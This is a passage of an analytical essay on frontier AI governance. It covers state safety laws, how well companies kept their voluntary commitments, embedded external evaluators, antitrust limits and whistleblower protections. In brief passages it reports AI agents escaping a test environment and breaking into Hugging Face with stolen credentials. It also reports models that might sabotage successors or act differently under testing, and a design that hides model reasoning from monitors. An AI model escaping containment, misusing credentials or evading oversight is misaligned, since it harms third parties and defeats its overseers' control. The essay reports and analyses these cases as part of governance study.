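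Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. It must notify California's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation, including a failure to follow its own framework.

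That last provision makes a company's promises legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. A cautious company breaks the law if it sets a low threshold for risk and doesn't keep to it, while a careless one may avoid breaking the law by setting a high threshold. This could tempt companies to write vaguer frameworks. The $1 million fine is also small, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Because companies keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, a dangerous model could fall below the law's computation threshold.

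New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and places similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, a much shorter deadline than California's. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has already opened registration for these companies, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

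Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits of chemical companies achieved little when auditors mainly checked whether procedures existed. Illinois's auditors will face the same problem if a company's framework contains few commitments they can test.

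### The gap between engineers and companies

| Instrument | Binds | Written by | Enforced by | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM code | ACM members | An ACM task force | ACM's ethics committee and Council | Expulsion |
| IEEE code | IEEE members | IEEE | A hearing board and the Board of Directors | Expulsion |
| BCS code | BCS members | BCS | BCS | Expulsion |
| White House and Seoul commitments | Companies that made them | Governments and companies | Nobody | None |
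| Safety frameworks | The company concerned | The company | The company, unless a law requires compliance | None without such a law |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Independent experts | The European Commission, under the AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | The state legislature | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
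| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | The state legislature | The attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, from 2027 | Large frontier developers | The state legislature | The state, with independent audits from 2028 | Set by the statute |

If the engineer who deleted the bad result worked for a large company in California, the state might fine the company for misleading the public about a catastrophic risk. The company could fire her, and ACM could expel her if she was a member, but she could immediately take a job testing models for a competitor.

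An engineer who follows ACM's code might conclude that a model should not be deployed, but her employer never agreed to the code and can release the model without her approval. California requires the company to follow its own framework, but the framework does not have to let her veto a release.

A law could connect the two sets of rules by making a named person vouch for each safety report. Since 2002, the chief executives of American public companies have had to personally certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certify false ones can go to prison. The EU code is a small step in this direction, because companies that sign its safety chapter must define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks. But if those people fail, the Commission can fine only the company.

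## Have AI companies kept the rules they wrote for themselves?

AI companies have kept some of their promises, ignored others and rewritten some of the most demanding ones. In many cases outsiders can't tell whether a promise was kept, because the companies never promised to publish the evidence.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments by July 2024, when Apple joined. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company got a point only if they found a document in which it showed that it had done what the indicator required. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 decisions, and the whole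 team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of advanced models. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but half of them did not make models that generate either, and mostly got these points automatically.

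Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, scoring 17% on average. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic reported having a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

The scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, which is only a rough guide to what they had done. A company that scored zero for security may still have protected its model weights. The companies had promised to publish only reports on their models' abilities, limits and safety, and a detailed account of their security could help thieves. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably reveal more without much danger. A point is also weak evidence of what a company did. Meta got one for protecting children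 because it worked with Thorn, an organisation that fights child sexual abuse, although the encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting such abuse there.

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is easier to check. Four more companies had joined the original 16, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 had not published a framework months after the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, one of which, Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in mid-2026. Missing the deadline was a clear breach of the promise, but it carried no penalty.

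The twelve companies that did publish frameworks did not commit to much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the texts on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The paper accepts that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Its more worrying finding is that the commitments are often too vague for outsiders to predict what a company will do or determine whether it has kept its word. For example, if a company promises "appropriate" safeguards, hardly anything it does will clearly break the promise.

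### The safety index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The experts used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and the companies' survey answers.

Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity. The highest grade in that area was a D+ according to the published scorecard, although the accompanying summary suggests it was a C-.

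These grades depend heavily on the panel's standards. Some of its members are prominent critics of the industry, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A company that had promised very little could also keep every promise and still get an F.

The panel's specific criticisms are more useful than the grades because others can check them. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI has no procedure that links crossing a risk threshold to a decision about release, so its thresholds don't bind it in practice. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release that executives wanted. Clear thresholds would not help much at any of these companies unless somebody had the authority to enforce them.

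### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 version required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, confirms that the promise covered both developing and deploying models.

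Anthropic removed this promise on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that the company confirmed it would no longer follow its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates recommendations for the whole industry from what the company will do by itself. Anthropic now has a roadmap of safety goals, publishes regular risk reports and has outsiders review some of them. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if it considered itself the leader in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, two conditions that Anthropic itself judges.

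Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member who wrote that the new policy allowed more flexible responses than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Anthropic (2026) also presented the change as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

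The argument about competition is serious. Suppose Anthropic stopped training for a year because it could not make its next model safe, while three competitors trained similar models with weaker safeguards. The public would face much the same danger, and Anthropic would have less money for safety research and less influence on legislation. But all this was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to pause is most valuable when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is usually when competitors are close behind or ahead. The new condition no longer applies once Anthropic thinks it has lost the lead, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

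Whether Anthropic broke its word depends partly on what counts as breaking it. It replaced the rule openly, so a model trained after 24 February could not violate it. But Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider the change itself a broken commitment, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless. They have a point, since people who trusted Anthropic in 2023 because of this promise can no longer rely on it. Anthropic lists three more versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026. California's law allows such changes if the company explains them.

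The promises still had some value. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators had working examples to copy, and their laws remain in force even though Anthropic, which wrote the first framework, has since weakened it.

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the company's decision to drop the pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist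 Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Another signatory, Max Tegmark, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, whose index had ranked Anthropic first four months earlier. His signature is consistent with that ranking, since Anthropic got only a C+. But the statement singles out Anthropic, which makes and publishes more commitments than most of its competitors and so gives critics more to hold against it. If critics fault only companies with demanding rules for relaxing them, other companies will learn to write weaker rules.

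### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had said before Anthropic did that their safeguards might depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax a safeguard if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

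The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Its reviewers think these "moving goalposts" have undermined safety frameworks in general. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have created a durable alternative.

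Conditions like OpenAI's are understandable for one company but risky when every company has them. If a careless firm releases a dangerous model, a more careful firm may lower its safeguards to slightly above that level, and a third can then cite both to justify lowering its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its competitor slows this process but does not prevent it.

All four of these companies also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026, according to the institute. Reasonable people disagree about whether AI companies should work with armed forces, but the reversals show that a company can remove even a clear prohibition when its commercial or political interests change.

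### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this isn't enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use. And a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees.

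In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such access to outside evaluators and asked other companies to do the same. The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six members have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to redact certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

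METR published its first results under close access on 5 November, after spending eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three times.

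Readers cannot check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since competitors would value details of how to train better models, and spreading them could make the race more dangerous. But the redactions also require the public to trust METR, and they let the company under examination choose how much the public could see. METR had at least negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether they affected its findings.

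Anthropic also cancelled part of METR's work, a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. It did so midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This outside check would have been a good test of the company's priorities, because computing power is expensive and whatever goes to one purpose is unavailable for the other.

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) had found that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.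 Anthropic still interprets its own test results, but an outside reviewer can now see much of the same evidence and publish a different interpretation.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge on 12 September 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish their own findings, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

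| Assessor | Company | Time or staff | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people | Risks across the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine the company's control of them or their successors |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |

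Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly what limited its work as essential to the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what its staff plan to assess, what they expect to publish and the conditions they will work under. These disclosures let readers judge how much weight a favourable report deserves.

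NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees but welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He thinks OpenAI may well have met its weaker obligation under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

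By 4 December, Apollo Research was already complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the safety pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits might prevent Apollo from finding out whether OpenAI's models can act against users. If the pilot ends without a finding, OpenAI should not get credit for a clean result.

Assessors also need employees to speak frankly. That may be harder at OpenAI because in October it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about contact with METR.

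### Is this inspection?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The daily work may be similar, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors or redact their findings. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that METR is too small and too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. One member of its team at Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

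Gyges is right about authority but wrong to conclude that METR is no meaningful check. A captured evaluator would hardly have published its doubts about Anthropic's threshold or drawn attention to the redactions. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It is financially more independent than the nuclear industry's inspectors at INPO, whose salaries come from the companies they inspect.

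INPO is much stronger in other ways, because an insurer and a government regulator back it. METR and Apollo Research can only publish what they find, and METR admits that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. They also have no agreed standard to inspect against. At a conference in October, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare.

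Under the current arrangements, evaluators can therefore inspect only what a company agrees to show them. These inspections are far better than the one-day visit to the Serbsky Institute in 1973, since the evaluators stay for weeks and see internal data. But as with the World Psychiatric Association's planned mission to China, the host can withdraw its consent. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem, because it has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

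### Why companies can't easily bind each other

The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that a single company cannot slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor. If no company will pause alone, they could all agree on a rule and punish anyone who breaks it, so that caution would not put any one of them at a commercial disadvantage. But the companies would have to trust one another's reports about secret projects, and each would gain a great deal by cheating. They would also risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition.

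The US Supreme Court considered a safety argument for such a restriction in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a potential client until the client had chosen an engineer, which prevented competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy designs and endanger the public. The court rejected this defence because Congress had decided that competition was in the public interest, and anyone who thought it too dangerous in a particular occupation had to persuade Congress to make an exception.

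The ruling left professional codes legal, and the court accepted that ethical rules can sometimes promote competition. The Frontier Model Forum already publishes joint technical reports on safety. If AI companies agreed to report test results in the same format, customers could compare their models more easily, and a court would probably approve. An agreement not to release more powerful models for six months would be much riskier legally. The companies would have to argue that unrestrained competition endangers the public, which is very close to the argument the court rejected when the engineers made it.

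In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, September 2026). The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and executives expressing the same opinion is weak evidence of one. American law also generally lets competitors lobby the government together for stricter rules. But even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend, and private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their damages.

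Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety with each other. Without one, lawyers may advise companies to avoid even harmless conversations, such as how long each would need to test a dangerous capability. Altman replied that safety work need not wait for a waiver, and companies can already do much of it. A waiver could also let the largest developers collude by agreeing on "safety" requirements that smaller competitors cannot afford, or by agreeing to delay better models while still charging for the old ones.

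In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with routine cooperation and is easier to correct than a badly drafted exemption, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'. To pause together, the companies would probably need Congress to authorise their agreement or to impose the same pause on all of them.

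## What happens to AI developers who refuse or report?

When an AI company weakens a safeguard or rushes a test, its staff usually find out first. A code could require them to refuse to take part, as the Declaration of Hawaii required of psychiatrists, or to report the danger, as Blomquist wanted. They could lose their jobs for doing either. American law protects some employees who report, but few who refuse work that is dangerous but legal.

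### Dual loyalty at an AI company

Dual loyalty is a conflict between a practitioner's duty to the people they serve and the demands of an employer or the state. A prison doctor faces it when the governor wants a sick hunger striker declared fit, and a safety researcher at an AI company faces it when she finds a fault that would delay a valuable product. Unlike the doctor, who sees his patient, the researcher will probably never meet anyone her company's model harms.

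AI companies pay many researchers partly in shares earned over several years. Someone who leaves early loses the shares not yet earned and, if the company is private, can usually sell the others only when the company allows it. A foreign researcher may also depend on her employer for a visa. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

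Dismissed employees also lose access to the evidence held by the company. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Tomek Korbak in October 2026, a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. By then it is too late to gather proof of a danger, and an employee who copied files beforehand has probably broken a confidentiality agreement.

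AI researchers are in great demand, so most could find other work quickly. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, and they may all refuse to hire a researcher known for talking to outsiders.

Employers can also influence what researchers publish without firing anyone. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on preparing for very capable AI, left in October 2024 and complained of increasing limits on what he could publish (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former colleague, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on research into risks, and thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. The economist Tom Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, dismissed this claim in an internal memo, according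 to Windows Central. The three former employees worked on different subjects and made similar complaints, though they may have had grievances against the company.

Some people resign instead of reporting. According to 10News, Mrinank Sharma, who headed safeguards research at Anthropic, published a resignation letter suggesting that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles guided its actions. Resigning makes it easier to speak, but it ends a researcher's access to new evidence, and the company can hire a successor who objects less.

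### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it. Those who refused risked losing all their shares, including those they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed from mentioning that it existed, so the public may mistake former employees' silence for approval.

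Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back shares.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and not to retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

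The request about publishing is the hardest to accept. An employee would decide for herself that the other channels had failed, and if she was wrong, nobody could take the information back. Details of a model's weakness could help the people most likely to exploit it. The request is more reasonable where no independent organisation exists to hear the concern first.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic but sceptical. It called the safety argument "a bit tedious" when the harms of language models had been "funnier than they have been terrifying". The signatories did give few specific examples, but that may have been either because they had little to report or because they were bound by confidentiality agreements. The point about harms was fair in 2024, but two years later AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers.

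Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could stop staff from reporting to regulators. In August 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley asked Altman for records of changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to make disclosures, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

In April 2024 OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI had earlier officially warned him for sending the board a memo about the company's weak protection against espionage. If he is right, even reporting a concern to the company's own board was risky.

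### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

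On 1 September The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to humans. Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning for signs that it is planning something harmful, so they would lose a useful warning if that reasoning became less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company had other reasons to worry about security, since police had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging one of its meeting rooms.

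In September, security staff summoned the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher then at the nonprofit Redwood Research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI had not approved Signal for such conversations, but said its use was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

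The company dismissed all three on 1 October. Eight days later, it said publicly that a "thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that it could not do its work without a high level of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publicly describe the information or what each person had done with it.

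In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the article about Astra. They argued that they had no motive, because the article had undermined their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to designs that are hard to monitor. They also denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

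Korbak reported that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He added in the letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and that he had tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Balesni had been discussing monitoring with other companies. He believed senior executives supported this, and he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

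Wang says OpenAI's complaint against her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but nobody had raised this allegation with them.

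OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR, which seems to contradict Korbak. But both could be telling the truth if the company objected to what he told METR, or to how he sent it, and not to the contact itself. The Signal messages do not settle the matter, because people use disappearing messages both to hide leaks and to keep ordinary conversations private, and neither side can easily prove what deleted messages contained. Greenblatt's employer, Redwood, had helped METR test OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, but permission to test a monitoring system would not cover the design of a new model.

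There is therefore too little public evidence to show who is right. Without revealing any secrets to the public, OpenAI could have told each of the three in writing which rule they had broken. Because it apparently didn't, its remaining staff cannot tell which contacts with outsiders are safe. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations. Such guidance would be useful even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them.

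On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the members wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom and why this justified dismissal. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer.

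Citing The New York Times, the same letter describes an earlier warning. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees raised the problem internally, as companies prefer, without success.

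The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November, although the assessors got less access than Altman had promised.

### Which reports the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from punishing a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk, or for reporting a violation of SB 53 itself. It also forbids them from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, and is still protected if that belief turns out to be wrong.

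An employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, her managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported every month and regularly pass reports to their directors. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule matters because companies can usually find some policy that an employee they want to dismiss has broken.

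SB 53's protection has three large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may not qualify. It protects reports of danger only if the danger is catastrophic by the law's definition, which excludes most serious harms. And it does not protect reports to journalists or independent evaluators. Even if Korbak had told METR about a catastrophic danger, the law would not have protected that report, because METR is not one of the recipients it covers.

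The law also does little to protect outside critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person nonprofit that worked on SB 53, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill and intimidate his organisation, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had demanded documents from Encode as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk, in which Encode had supported some of Musk's arguments.

California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every job, but only if they report a suspected breach of the law or refuse to take part in one. New York's also protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, or who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity, even if that activity is legal. Of the American laws described here, New York's comes closest to the duty to refuse in the Declaration of Hawaii.

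The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can go straight to a public authority, and the European AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them. They can also go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a law without technically breaking it, so it may protect people who report a company for exploiting a loophole.

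Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice must promote a healthy attitude to risk among their staff. The code's examples of how to do this include not retaliating against people who tell the authorities about serious risks from a model, whether or not the company has broken a law.

In May 2025 Senator Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill. As introduced, it would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to make workers waive these rights or take disputes to private arbitration.

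| Law | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators |
| California's general law | All employees | A suspected breach of the law | Public authorities, managers, internal investigators |
| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A suspected breach of the law, or a substantial danger to the public | Managers and public bodies |
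| EU directive | Workers, contractors, applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |
| Federal bill, as introduced | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, or a substantial danger to the public | Managers, federal authorities and Congress |

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco discovers that a chatbot is persuading some depressed users to stop taking their medication. Her managers know about it but release a new version without fixing it. The harm is serious, but it will not kill 50 people in one incident, and she may not be able to point to a law the company has broken. SB 53 would probably not protect her if she reported it, and neither California law would protect her if she refused to work on the release. If she worked in the company's New York office, she would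 have a good case for protection whether she reported the problem or refused the work.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon

Employees can refuse more easily if their company takes the same position, but the company may then come under pressure itself. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier from defence work on security grounds.

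Anthropic challenged its designations as a supply chain risk in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

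The two courts considered different designations, so both rulings can stand, but companies will find it hard to draw a lesson from them. The California court protected Anthropic's right to state its limits, while the appeals court let the government exclude Anthropic because it had the control to enforce them. Almost any company that trains and updates its own models has similar control, so a code that required companies to keep the power to stop harmful uses might make their products look less secure to the military.

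The government has a reasonable concern. A commander cannot rely on a system that its supplier might change or withdraw during an operation, and voters elect governments, not AI executives, to decide how the armed forces fight. These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but weaker reasons for it to call a company a security risk after that company openly stated its conditions.

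The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI made an agreement with the department around the time Anthropic's talks collapsed, and said the agreement contained similar limits. If those limits are effective, Anthropic may have helped establish them. Otherwise, its refusal mainly moved the work to a competitor, much as the Pentagon turned to psychologists when psychiatrists would not take part in interrogations.

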